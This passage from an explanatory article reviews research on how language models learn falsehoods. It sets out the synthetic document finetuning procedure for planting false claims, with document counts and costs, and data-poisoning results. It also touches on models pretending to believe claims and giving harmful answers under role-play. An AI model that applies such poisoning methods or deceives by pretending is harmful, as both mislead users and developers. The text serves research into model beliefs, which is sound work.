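where $p_0$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct solution, and $p_1$ to $p_N$ are those of the $N$ possible wrong ones. In the example the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. That is the null, the score of a model that matches the frequencies in its training text and prefers neither side. The results were as follows.

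| Weights in the model | Share against random errors | Share against a consistent false rule | The same, for solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

In a model with 86 million weights, the correct solution had a modest advantage over random errors. The result was almost the same on a separate collection of problems, at 59.4%. Comparing the correct solution only with the wrong solution that appeared in training would have given 77.6%, about three times as far above chance.

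The smaller models could have low figures even if they had a small preference for truth. A weak model gives some probability to strings it has never seen, and all of them are counted as wrong. In a check with no wrong solutions in the training text, the correct answer's share was 99.7% for the largest of these models and only 64.1% for the smallest.

When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, the true ones had no advantage at any model size. They even seemed to do slightly worse, which Krestnikov attributes to length. The false solutions were on average 0.58 tokens shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable because a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the gap was about half as large, and in the largest model the true solutions' share came within a percentage point of 50%.

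When the truth has no other advantage, a model's preference depends on how often correct and false solutions appear in the training text. When solutions that followed a false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90%. Random errors did far less harm, even in large numbers. With four different errors for every correct solution, the largest model still gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected if it did not favour the truth.

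Even a model with no preference for truth will often give the right answer when errors vary. In the example above, a program that always picks the most likely answer picks the correct one, because the errors are split among different wrong answers. Models trained with random errors solved more new problems than models trained with a consistent false rule, 52.8% against 35.5% at the largest model size. This variation in errors is probably a large part of why text full of mistakes can produce accurate models, but it doesn't protect against a misconception that everyone states in the same way.

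### Is truth easier to compress?

The paper's title refers to a more ambitious explanation, based on compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, since predictable text takes less space to store. One short set of rules generates all the correct solutions, while each random error has to be stored separately. A consistent false rule may be as short as the true one, so compression would favour neither. This explanation fits the contrast in the table. It also implies that models should favour the truth more strongly as the false system becomes more complicated, which Krestnikov tested in two ways.

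One experiment used several false rules for each type of problem and picked among them at random. With one false rule, the smallest model preferred the correct solution in 47% of pairs. This jumped to 79% with two rules and reached 90% with ten. The jump was the main evidence for compression in the first version of the paper. But the correct solution's share of the total probability was almost the same with one rule (47.9%) and two (47.8%), and fell to 38.7% with ten. The preference rose only because the errors split their probability among more forms.

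The other experiment used a single false rule and made it longer. The rule replaced a product $a \times b$ with $a \times b + T[|a| \bmod L]$, where $T$ is a table of $L$ fixed numbers. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the largest model's share for the true answer rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when the comparison included only the wrong answer used in training. When the comparison included every wrong answer the table could have produced, the share fell slightly, to 51.3%. Models that had not learned the table spread their guesses over its entries.

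The latest version of the paper therefore withdraws the claims that preference for truth grows with the complexity of the falsehood, that this preference exists at every size, and that consistent errors do worse than chance in a way that needs explaining. Compression remains a possible interpretation, but neither experiment supports it.

The table experiment also produced an exception to the main finding. When the table has a single entry, the rule adds the same number to the first product in every problem, which is as consistent as a false rule can be. Yet the largest model assigned 55.6% of the probability to the truth, and the smallest assigned 62.6%. It may matter that this rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

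The predictability of errors seems to matter more than their complexity. A further experiment with larger models kept the same family of about 17 possible wrong answers and changed only how the error was chosen from among them. When the choice was random, a model with 474 million weights assigned 54.9% of the probability to the truth. That share fell to 43.4% when the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error, so that the model could learn which error to expect. When the choice depended on two or three digits, it was harder to learn, and the truth's share was about 49%. The contrast between random and learnable errors held in models with up to 3 billion weights.

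These models still favoured the correct answer, which had 65% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the digit pointed to. The lower share may mean only that the models were less sure of their arithmetic, and the two training collections did not contain the same problems.

Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. One version replaced names consistently, so that every France became Japan and every Paris became Tokyo. Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of new pairs, which is close to chance. When each name changed at random, models preferred the original in about 70% of pairs. We can learn little from that result, because there were so many possible substitutions that even a model with no preference for true text would have preferred the original in nearly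 every pair.

These models started with random weights and were trained on nothing else. When a model's training data comes from the web, a claim that Tokyo is the capital of France appears alongside maps, timetables and novels that imply otherwise. Few falsehoods are consistent with all the related text, so the real web may expose more of them than these experiments do. A small test by Krestnikov suggests the same. When the training problems included checks that tied the false rule to other kinds of mathematics, the largest model favoured the truth in 60.5% of pairs, up from 51.4% without them. But this result comes only from comparing pairs, which can mislead.

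### Truthful and untruthful writers

On the web, right and wrong answers often come from different kinds of writers. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) hypothesised that a model groups sources that tend to be accurate and write in similar ways into a truthful "persona", and unreliable sources into an untruthful one. They proposed that the model then infers from the context which persona the text comes from and continues accordingly. If so, a model could favour the truth on a topic where most of its training text is wrong, as long as it can tell which writers to imitate.

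They first looked for signs of this in Alpaca, an early open chat model. A probe of Alpaca's activations while the model processed a question could predict, somewhat better than chance, whether its answer would be truthful. They then finetuned Alpaca on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Finetuning on false answers lowered it to 10%, and finetuning on ordinary trivia did not help. Knowing that blood type does not affect personality doesn't help a model answer questions about the climate, so Alpaca must have learned something more general than individual facts.

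The model finetuned on truthful answers may have learned only a habit of answering "no", which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. The surface features that Namjoo and colleagues found make this worry more serious. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful finetuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful finetuning lowered it to 31%. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads between topics is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

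In a second, more controlled experiment, the researchers trained small models on equations by invented authors, who used mathematical symbols with either a true or a false meaning. When some authors were reliable about every symbol and others about none, the models generalised this pattern to new authors, giving true answers about a fourth symbol for an author who had been reliable on three. When each author was right about a different set of symbols, the models did not generalise this way and gave false answers even for the most reliable new author.

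Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whoever wrote the equation. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one. If larger models do the same, they may still encode the correct answer when they repeat a falsehood. In this experiment, though, every equation was labelled with its author, and authors are seldom so easy to identify in real text.

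*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why training would reward a model for tracking truth. If false statements tend to appear together, a model that notices one can better predict the next. The researchers trained a one-layer model on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of text, but its activations began to separate true pairs from false ones only after about 7,500. Llama 3 8B, a real but fairly small model, showed the predicted effect. The probability it gave to the correct ending of a third sentence was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

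It is less clear whether falsehoods cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events in the same news article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an event can be labelled "certainly false" because the article accurately reports that it did not happen.

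In the one-layer model, the "true" answer is the one that usually goes with its subject, and the false ones are random. A model that separates them has learned to tell usual answers from unusual ones, which is different from telling truth from falsehood. Joshi and colleagues also leave open whether the features that accurate writers share have much to do with accuracy. A model might well class writers as truthful if they agreed on a falsehood and wrote like an encyclopedia.

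### Repeating falsehoods to a trained model

Developers often keep a model current by continuing its pretraining on newer text, so falsehoods can also reach a model that already knows the right answer. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested this on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They took 52 well-established facts and gave each one a plausible false rival: the tiger as the fastest animal, or 1922 as the end of the First World War. They wrote both versions in the styles of news reports, encyclopedias, forums, academic papers and social media, and varied the proportion of false statements. (At least one rival was not clearly false. It said that hockey players hit a ball, and some of the documents were about street hockey, where they do.)

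| False statements in the training text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

The training text contained only statements about these facts, so a dose of 10% means one false statement for every nine true ones on the same subject, not that a tenth of an ordinary collection of text was false. An earlier abstract of *Layer of Truth* said that beliefs flip after "minimal poisoned exposure", but few flipped at the lowest dose.

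The 50% dose is the most informative. By Bayes' rule, equal numbers of equally credible statements for and against a fact cancel out, so a reasoner that began nearly certain of the capital of France should remain so. These models instead gave the false answer about 30% of the time, and between a quarter and a third of their answers matched neither the true nor the false version. Their prior knowledge protected them somewhat, but much less than it should have.

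A model usually gave the same answer through a long stretch of training and then switched within a few checkpoints. Early on, it could give fluent explanations for the new answer, such as that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, its explanations broke down into loops and fragments, and its commonsense reasoning became much worse. Training on true statements alone did far less harm. Some of the later errors may therefore come from general damage rather than a changed belief.

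Churina and colleagues restored up to 57% of the flipped answers by copying activations from the original model into the retrained one. This is weak evidence that the old knowledge survived retraining, since the copied activations may themselves contain the right answer.

Concrete and common facts shifted most, while specialised facts shifted less. This is the opposite of what we would expect if repetition in pretraining protected a fact from later falsehoods.

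## Which false facts can be trained into a model?

Churina and colleagues changed some of a model's answers by training it on short false statements, but the training also damaged the model. Other researchers have tried to plant a single falsehood without changing the rest of what a model knows. They want to overwrite dangerous knowledge with harmless errors, set traps that would expose a misaligned model, and build models with known flaws for testing. Some falsehoods, such as a wrong referendum result, are far easier to plant than others, such as a wrong law of physics.

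### Three ways to plant a claim

The simplest method is to state the claim in the system prompt. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude write 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible and kept the one that worked best. Pasting a description of the false claim straight into the prompt worked less well.

Direct editing changes the weights without training on any documents. Slocum and colleagues used a method called AlphaEdit, which treats one part of the model as a kind of lookup table. Inside a layer, a matrix of weights $W$ turns one list of numbers into another. When the model has just read the words "cake baking", the list going in is $k$, and the list coming out, $Wk$, pushes the model towards "350°F". AlphaEdit looks for the layer that matters most to this answer. It works out which output $v$ would push the model towards "450°F" instead, and then finds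 a change $\Delta$ to the matrix such that, at least approximately,

$$(W + \Delta)k = v \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta K_0 = 0.$$

The columns of $K_0$ are the layer's input vectors when the model processes 20,000 passages from Wikipedia. Because $\Delta K_0$ is zero, the layer's outputs for those passages stay the same, so an edit about cakes should not affect the model's answers about France.

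AlphaEdit can only replace one object with another in a short sentence. Slocum and colleagues wanted to plant longer stories, so they split each one into single-sentence edits, many of which did not fit this format. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment. If the sentence includes the year, state and subject, $k$ also contains traces of those words, and the edit attaches the new answer to the wrong thing. The method's poor results below therefore come partly from using it on a task it was not designed for.

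Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) imitates the way a model learns facts in pretraining. The model trains on thousands of documents that take the claim for granted. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the procedure, in which another language model does most of the writing:

1. The researchers prepare an invented background, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake example, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F and use frozen butter.
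2. They reduce the background to a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, the writing model lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
4. It turns each type into more specific ideas, and writes several documents for each idea.
5. It criticises and revises every document, removing contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name here]".
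6. The researchers finetune the target model on the documents as if they were additional pretraining text.

The background fills in details that a one-line edit leaves open. For example, if gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the background can specify whether the Earth's year changes length or something keeps it the same. Hase and colleagues had raised this kind of problem about model editing. The background also supplies evidence. For the planted claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence, it included a discoverer named Elena Marconi, an analysis of 14 million trades and a set of brain scans, all of them invented.

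Slocum and colleagues added two things to the procedure. They mixed the 40,000 documents about a claim with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and they put a fixed marker at the start of every synthetic document. They trained the model to predict the text after the marker, but not the marker itself. The model could therefore learn to produce such text when the marker was present and not to raise the subject in ordinary conversation. Without these additions, it kept bringing up the planted claim in answers to unrelated questions. The documents for each claim averaged about 500 tokens, 20 million in total, and cost about $80 to write with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 nano.

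In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), all the documents about a claim agree with each other. Krestnikov's small models showed almost no preference for the truth over an equally consistent false rule, but they started from random weights, whereas a model that goes through SDF has usually learned the right answer already.

### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues tried each of the three methods on Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false claims, planting one claim at a time. They sorted the claims into four classes by how hard they expected each would be to plant.

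| Class | Number | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the training cutoff | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect. | Nothing in the training data |
| Events before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022. | News reports |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four. | Specialist knowledge |
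| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Basic knowledge |

These classes are rough. The egregious class includes both the cake claim and the claim that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places. The published list of false claims also includes an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025. That attack happened, so any falsehood must have been in details the list omits.

The main question was whether a model would apply a claim in its work as well as repeat it on request. Slocum and colleagues tested this in three ways, none of which mentioned the claim:

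- Practical tasks: the model writes code for a smart oven, or a web page with a sample recipe.
- Causal implications: it answers a question about something the claim would affect, such as heat safety rules in commercial bakeries.
- Fermi estimates: it makes a rough calculation that depends on the claim through several steps. A bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

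Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer better fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers discarded answers it found ambiguous. In practical tasks, the judge had to treat doubtful answers as ambiguous, but in the causal questions, it generally counted an answer that did not mention the false claim as fitting the true version. Because these rules differed, the scores are better for comparing methods within a test than for comparing tests.

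AlphaEdit mostly failed in all three tests. It often planted one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief, and adding more rewordings of each sentence did not reliably help.

Prompting and SDF both worked well in practical tasks, except with the egregious claims. This is more surprising for SDF, because its documents looked like articles and textbooks rather than like the tasks. Both methods also affected the model's causal reasoning and estimates. In one test, a user asked whether a master's course in finance should require classes in psychology and neuroscience. When prompting or SDF had planted the Fibonacci claim, the model recommended these classes and cited Marconi's research. After AlphaEdit, it weighed both sides and never mentioned Fibonacci.

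Claims taught through SDF could affect a model's answers on distantly related topics and in other languages. A model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models trained only on English documents repeated the documents' claims as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports that, at least for opinions, the effects weaken with distance from the training topic. After finetuning on liberal or conservative conversations, models' political shifts were weaker on less closely related questions, though the finetuning still affected a separate task involving gender bias.

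On these tests, prompting looks about as good as SDF. Wang and colleagues, working mainly with Claude 3.5 Haiku, likewise found that a system prompt worked at least as well as SDF for plausible claims, but much worse for egregious ones. For plausible claims, the two methods produce different results when someone disputes the claim.

High scores for events after the cutoff are also less a result of the training, because the unmodified Llama model already tended towards many of the false versions.

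Sutradhar and Roger have since combined training with prompting. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims and put each document's claim in a tagged part of the system prompt, so that the model would learn to believe whatever the tag contained. They then filled the tag with claims that the model had never trained on, and counted how often it acted on a claim without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions, this happened 9% of the time with the unmodified model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. (The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and rates were lower on claims from two public datasets.)

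On causal questions and estimates, this single model did nearly as well as models each trained with SDF on one claim. It did worse on events after the cutoff, though one might expect these to be the easiest. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model knew nothing about these events, so it attributed the claim to the prompt. A lack of contrary knowledge makes a claim easier for a model to accept, but it may also make it easier for the model to tell where the claim came from.

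### How well plausibility predicts success

Wang and colleagues had already found that claims were harder to plant the more they contradicted a model's earlier training. In their strictest test, they gave the model descriptions of the true and false versions and asked it to reason about which was more likely to be true. The model favored the false version most when it described an event after the training cutoff, less when it described an earlier event, and least when it was egregiously false. After training on the false inverse cube law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it to solve a physics problem, but chose the inverse square law when given both descriptions.

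Slocum and colleagues replaced the rough classes with a measurement. Before any training, they gave the model multiple-choice questions with two options, one true ($T$) and one false ($F$), and recorded the probability it gave to each. A claim's score is the average, over $n$ questions, of the logarithm of the false option's share:

$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p_i(F)}{p_i(F) + p_i(T)}.$$

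If the model gives 450°F a probability of 1% and 350°F a probability of 99%, the logarithm is −4.6. If it gives methane in Roman concrete a probability of 30%, the logarithm is −1.2. Slocum and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that used this logarithm to predict how often the model would side with the claim after SDF. For most of their tests, $r^2$ was near 0.6, so the curve accounted for about 60% of the variation among the 24 claims.

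The model's own ratings, from 1 (impossible) through 5 (false but conceivable) to 10 (true), predicted success only weakly. One likely reason is that the scale is coarse at the bottom. A model might give the lowest rating to claims with probabilities of 1% and 0.001%, although their log-odds differ by 6.9. A model's stated judgment of a claim can also differ from the probability it gives to the words, as Hase and colleagues pointed out.

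A Bayesian reasoner would show the same pattern, so the 60% doesn't establish that models resist implausible claims more than they should. If training added the same amount to the log-odds of every claim, the plausible claims would still finish highest because they started with higher odds. To find out whether models resist too much, we would need to know how much training changed each claim's log-odds, rather than their final values.

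A claim's plausibility is also hard to separate from how much of a model's other knowledge it would contradict. One planted claim was that Jedek, a little-known language of Malaysia, died out with its last speaker in March 2022. Almost nothing else a model knows depends on this. But if arithmetic varied from place to place, most of what the model knows about science and money would be wrong. Gärdenfors's notion of entrenchment would describe this difference at least as well as a low prior does.

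We also can't tell from this experiment whether accuracy helps, because all 24 claims were meant to be false. A fair test would train the model on true and false claims that it found equally plausible beforehand, using the same number of documents for each. If the model came to believe the true claims no more easily than the false ones, that would be strong evidence that plausibility matters rather than accuracy itself.

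### The number and quality of documents

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to find out how many SDF needs. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000, the models gave the false answer to most direct questions about subtle claims and about events before the cutoff. Belief in egregious claims kept increasing with more documents.

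Repeating a smaller set of documents could sometimes replace writing more of them. When the researchers reduced the number of different documents but kept the amount of training fixed, the model's belief in the more plausible claims did not weaken, but its belief in egregious ones did. For example, the model agreed that programmers routinely skip any code marked with an "ignore below" comment in 80% of open-ended answers after training on 40,000 different documents, but in only 50% after training on 2,000 documents repeated about 20 times each.

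The variety of the training documents mainly affected how well the model could use a claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different instructions had generated them. When all the documents were paraphrases of the background, the model answered direct questions about the claim as well as ever, but it was much worse at using the claim in practical tasks and estimates. The finetuned model that Lampinen and colleagues tested on invented celebrities had a similar weakness. Apparently, a model can learn to repeat a claim from a narrow set of sentences but needs to see it in many settings before it can use it.

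Belief also depends on whether the documents agree with one another. Wang and colleagues originally reported that the revision step greatly strengthened belief. Two months later, they found that a bug had kept the writing model from receiving the invented background when it wrote the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted the story. Once they fixed this, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of consistency directly by starting with poor documents and improving one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the background, or having them support the claim more clearly and directly, helped a lot, while making them more realistic helped much less.

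The form of the training text matters somewhat. Plain explanatory passages worked less well than documents of recognisable types. Invented conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents, as long as the model trained on both sides of the conversation. Adding a system prompt stating the same claim did not reliably strengthen a belief planted by SDF, and it noticeably weakened belief in the egregious claims. Slocum and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps stating an absurd claim outright makes it easier for a model to notice the absurdity.

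The change to the weights can be very small. Slocum and colleagues trained a compact set of adjustments to Llama's matrices instead of retraining all its weights. When they limited these adjustments to the simplest possible kind (rank one), one pass through the documents planted claims poorly, but ten passes restored strong belief. AlphaEdit therefore probably does not fail only because it changes so little. SDF has the advantage of training on thousands of examples that show what else should follow from the claim.

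### Larger models

So far, more capable models have not been better at seeing through false claims, even though they know more that contradicts those claims. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion weights. On open-ended questions, belief was near its maximum at most sizes. Larger models believed the claims more strongly on multiple-choice questions and when they had to compare the two backgrounds. Wang and colleagues found that three Claude models of increasing capability believed egregious claims to roughly the same degree.

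Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from a given amount of finetuning. If so, the same ability that would help a model notice a contradiction also helps it absorb the false claim. They developed their procedure on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which showed the strongest belief. Some tests on Gemma and Qwen gave results about 20% lower, so the procedure may just suit some models better than others.

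The most capable model the researchers tested was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI's finetuning service did not accept plain documents, so they used invented conversations instead, and belief in the false facts was again strongest in the largest model of the series. This trend gives no reason to expect that greater capability alone will protect a model from believing false facts. But models have improved greatly since GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and nobody has shown that the trend continues to the strongest models of late 2026.

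### Does finetuning on one claim resemble ordinary training?

In ordinary training, a false claim rarely appears in 40,000 documents that agree on every detail. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, warn against drawing conclusions about ordinary training from experiments that train a model on one narrow subject. Narrow finetuning does nothing to preserve the model's other behaviour, which may change in strange ways. It can also make the subject unnaturally prominent in the model's processing. Cloud and Slocum suspect that what a model learns this way is more fragile, and applies less well to related tasks, than what it learns in broader training.

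The worry about prominence arose because Slocum found that SDF models mentioned their planted claims in conversations only slightly related to them, and two colleagues found traces of the claims in the models' activations before anyone had asked a relevant question. In a later example, a model had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user wanted help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesman, the model suggested a character whose sister had died of ALS and brought up the drug's trial results.

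Ordinary web text and the masked marker made the models much less likely to bring up their planted claims and hardly weakened belief in them, though the models still brought them up too often. The models also mentioned the claims about as often when asked what true information they had recently learned as when asked what false information they had learned. They evidently recalled the subject easily, but their answers gave no sign that they could tell the claims were false.

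Sutradhar and Roger found a more troubling side effect in Qwen3-8B models that had gone through SDF on a single claim. These models were much worse than the original model at separating real things from fictional ones, although their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics had not fallen. To measure this, they asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, and compared the average probability of "real" for 24 real things with that for 24 fictional ones, some famous, such as Hogwarts, and others newly invented. Some of what looks like belief in a planted claim might therefore be a more general weakening of the model's ability to tell what is real. The model that they trained on thousands of different claims kept most of this ability, which suggests that the narrowness of single-claim training is at least part of the cause.

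Other evidence makes the experiments look more realistic. Wang and colleagues collected real news articles about events after a model's training cutoff, and found that the model learned the events about as well from the same amount of synthetic text. So the effect doesn't depend on the writing being artificial, though both sets of articles were equally narrow. Cloud and Slocum also point out that companies finetune models on narrow data, and that OpenAI lets customers do so. SDF realistically demonstrates what someone who controls a finetuning run can do for less than $100 per claim.

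SDF results are much weaker evidence about falsehoods on the web. In SDF, half of the training text concerns one claim. In a pretraining collection of ten trillion tokens, the same 20 million tokens would be one part in 500,000, and other documents on the subject would contradict them. Pretraining also comes before the model has settled knowledge that a falsehood would have to overcome. These differences could make false claims easier or harder to plant, so the figure of 2,000 to 10,000 documents is not an estimate of how many web pages would mislead a future model.

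### The dispute over deceiving models

Wang and colleagues raised ethical doubts about their own method. When asked, current models often express discomfort at the idea of being taught false information, and it is an open question whether such preferences deserve moral weight. A more practical concern is that if models come to expect people to routinely alter their beliefs, developers may find it harder to convince them of something true. Wang and colleagues advised caution outside research, and recommended that anyone who uses SDF on a widely deployed model tell the model so, even without revealing which claims are false.

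This did not satisfy the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, who argued in the online discussion of the work that the practice would set up a hostile relationship with models and make them more paranoid and distressed. Kulveit considered deliberately adding falsehoods during finetuning worse than the unavoidable falsehoods in web text and users' messages. Kulveit also expected the planted beliefs to be brittle, like the propaganda that Soviet party members could recite without quite believing it.

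Sam Marks, who worked on the method, accepted the concerns about hostility and distress for widely deployed models but thought they applied much less to research. Marks compared disclosure to a virology professor warning students on the first day that the course contains some deliberate errors, meant to hinder anyone who might misuse it. Most people would not feel betrayed by this or stop trusting the professor on other subjects. Marks considered brittleness an empirical question and noted that models told about the technique still could not identify which of their beliefs were synthetic.

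Kulveit replied that research and deployment are hard to separate. Experimenters often try to make a test look like real use, because the model may otherwise behave differently. But if a model cannot tell whether it is in a test, its reasons for distrust in tests also apply in real use. Marks admitted uncertainty about this and added that researchers already tell models many false things in the laboratory. Kulveit's point about separating research from deployment seems to me the strongest part of the case, because it doesn't depend on whether models have feelings or whether their planted beliefs are shallow.

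## Does a model trained on a falsehood believe it?

Kulveit predicted that planted beliefs would be brittle, and Marks replied that experiments would have to settle the question. Such experiments need to distinguish three cases that can look alike. The model may believe the claim. It may only repeat the claim, answering 450°F when someone asks how hot to bake a cake but writing 350°F into code for an oven. Or it may act as if it believes the claim, using 450°F everywhere because it takes this to be what someone wants, while still treating 350°F as the right answer.

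The oven code and the bakery budgets show that models do more than repeat the claim, at least for most of the plausible claims that Slocum and colleagues planted through synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The models could still be pretending to believe these claims, since a model playing a role consistently would also use them when writing code.

### The role-play objection

A model can score highly on Wang and colleagues' four tests of belief by following an instruction to pretend, so a high score cannot establish that it believes a claim. In an independent repeat of some of their experiments, researchers used a system prompt to instruct Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly because it contains so much sugar, which is false. The model scored 100% on all four tests, which included open questions and a reasoned choice between the true and false versions of the claim. It still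 scored nearly 100% when the researchers added to the prompt that the model had just been finetuned on something false.

A test of belief can be useful even if a model can fool it by pretending, just as a pregnancy test is useful even though anyone can fool it by adding hormones to the sample. Models normally answer a plain question with what they hold to be true, so the tests may work well as long as nobody has told the model to pretend. This seems right for ordinary models but is less reassuring for finetuned ones, because researchers who keep adjusting a finetuning method until the test scores rise could end up with one that teaches the model to pretend. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* concludes that finetuned models raise much the same problems of belief and motive as ordinary ones. It adds that a prompt sometimes appears to change what a model believes, so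 we can't assume that every prompted model is pretending.

Developers train models to avoid harm, so a model that is only pretending to believe a falsehood should stop when a false answer would hurt someone. One trial tested this by training Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents that treated bleach as a good sports drink, then having it answer users who clearly planned to drink bleach. The finetuned model seldom encouraged them. The highest rate of encouragement, about 20%, came from a model that had only been told to pretend. Weak training probably explains the finetuned model's low rate, since it also did badly on ordinary questions about the claim.

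Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test with claims they had planted more successfully. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model gave it much less often than the SDF models did, at least for subtle claims and for events before the training cutoff. This is good evidence that the SDF models were not acting, but it is not conclusive, because the prospect of harm does not always stop a model from role-playing. DeepSeek's R1 model has produced harmful answers in a scenario that its own reasoning described as fictional.

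They also trained a model to pretend. Each training conversation began with a system prompt that stated the false claim, labeled it false and told the model to act as if it were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. It had apparently learned to connect the claim with the instruction. Models trained on ordinary SDF documents keep using the claim without any instruction, which is hard to explain if they have learned only to pretend.

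### Warnings, criticism and debate

A model might also have learned a false answer without losing the true one, and return to the true one under scrutiny. Slocum and colleagues tested for this in three ways. One of the false claims they used was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022. 59% of voters rejected it.

In the mildest test, a system prompt warned the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles, according to what it actually believed. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while a model that had received the claim only in its prompt answered that voters had defeated the amendment. Across the 24 claims, the warning reduced the SDF models' belief slightly and the prompted models' belief greatly.

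In another test, the researchers asked each model to find the error in a passage that contained the false claim, and said the passage came from a different model with some false beliefs. The SDF model quibbled about whether a six-week abortion ban had remained blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model found the error and gave the correct figure, 59%.

The third test was the four-turn debate, in which Claude 4 Sonnet had instructions to point out contradictions and persuade the model that the claim was false. The SDF model defended the result by citing high turnout in rural counties, a detail from the invented background. The prompted model ended by calling its account problematic, without quite admitting that the amendment had failed.

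The debate was less demanding than it sounds because it tested resistance to pressure more than response to evidence. In the published exchange about Kansas, Claude argued that such a narrow win could hardly have had such immediate legal effects, but it never reported the real result. The argument is poor because an amendment that wins by four points has still won. Anyone who truly believed the 52% figure would have been right to stand firm.

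Evidence had a much larger effect. When a staged web search returned a full account of the true version, belief in the planted claims fell substantially. But an unmodified Llama moved about as far in the wrong direction when the search returned the false account. A detailed document seems to sway these models whether or not it is true, so the fall in belief does not show that the model had recognised the truth.

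Planted claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the exception in most of these tests. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On a behavioural definition, such a model partly believes the law, and reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether information about SDF would weaken a model's belief in the planted claims. In one trial, they trained Llama on 40,000 paraphrases of a public description of SDF before planting the claims. In another, they pasted the description into the prompt of a model already trained on the claims. Neither step weakened the model's belief.

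Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief either. The researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before answering. They varied the length of the reasoning in four ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps or telling the model to think as if for a full working day. Each time, they also asked it to look for contradictions with other facts. In one answer, the model noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, usually towards the truth for absurd claims and away from it for plausible ones.

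The reasoning in these tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens because Qwen3-32B only repeated itself after that. Newer models can reason usefully for much longer. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training had never rewarded their model for questioning its own beliefs, and a model rewarded for this might do better.

### What probes can detect

If acting and believing produce the same behaviour, they may still differ inside the model. A probe turns the activations $a$ from one of the model's layers into a probability that a statement is true:

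$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^{\top} a),$$

where $\sigma$ is again an S-shaped function and the weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations. In one simple version, $w$ is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

Slocum and colleagues first trained an ordinary probe on right and wrong answers to 200 general knowledge questions. They then applied it to the planted claims and counted how often it labelled the false version true and the true version false. It did so for most claims planted through SDF, except the most egregious, and for most claims that appeared only in the model's prompt.

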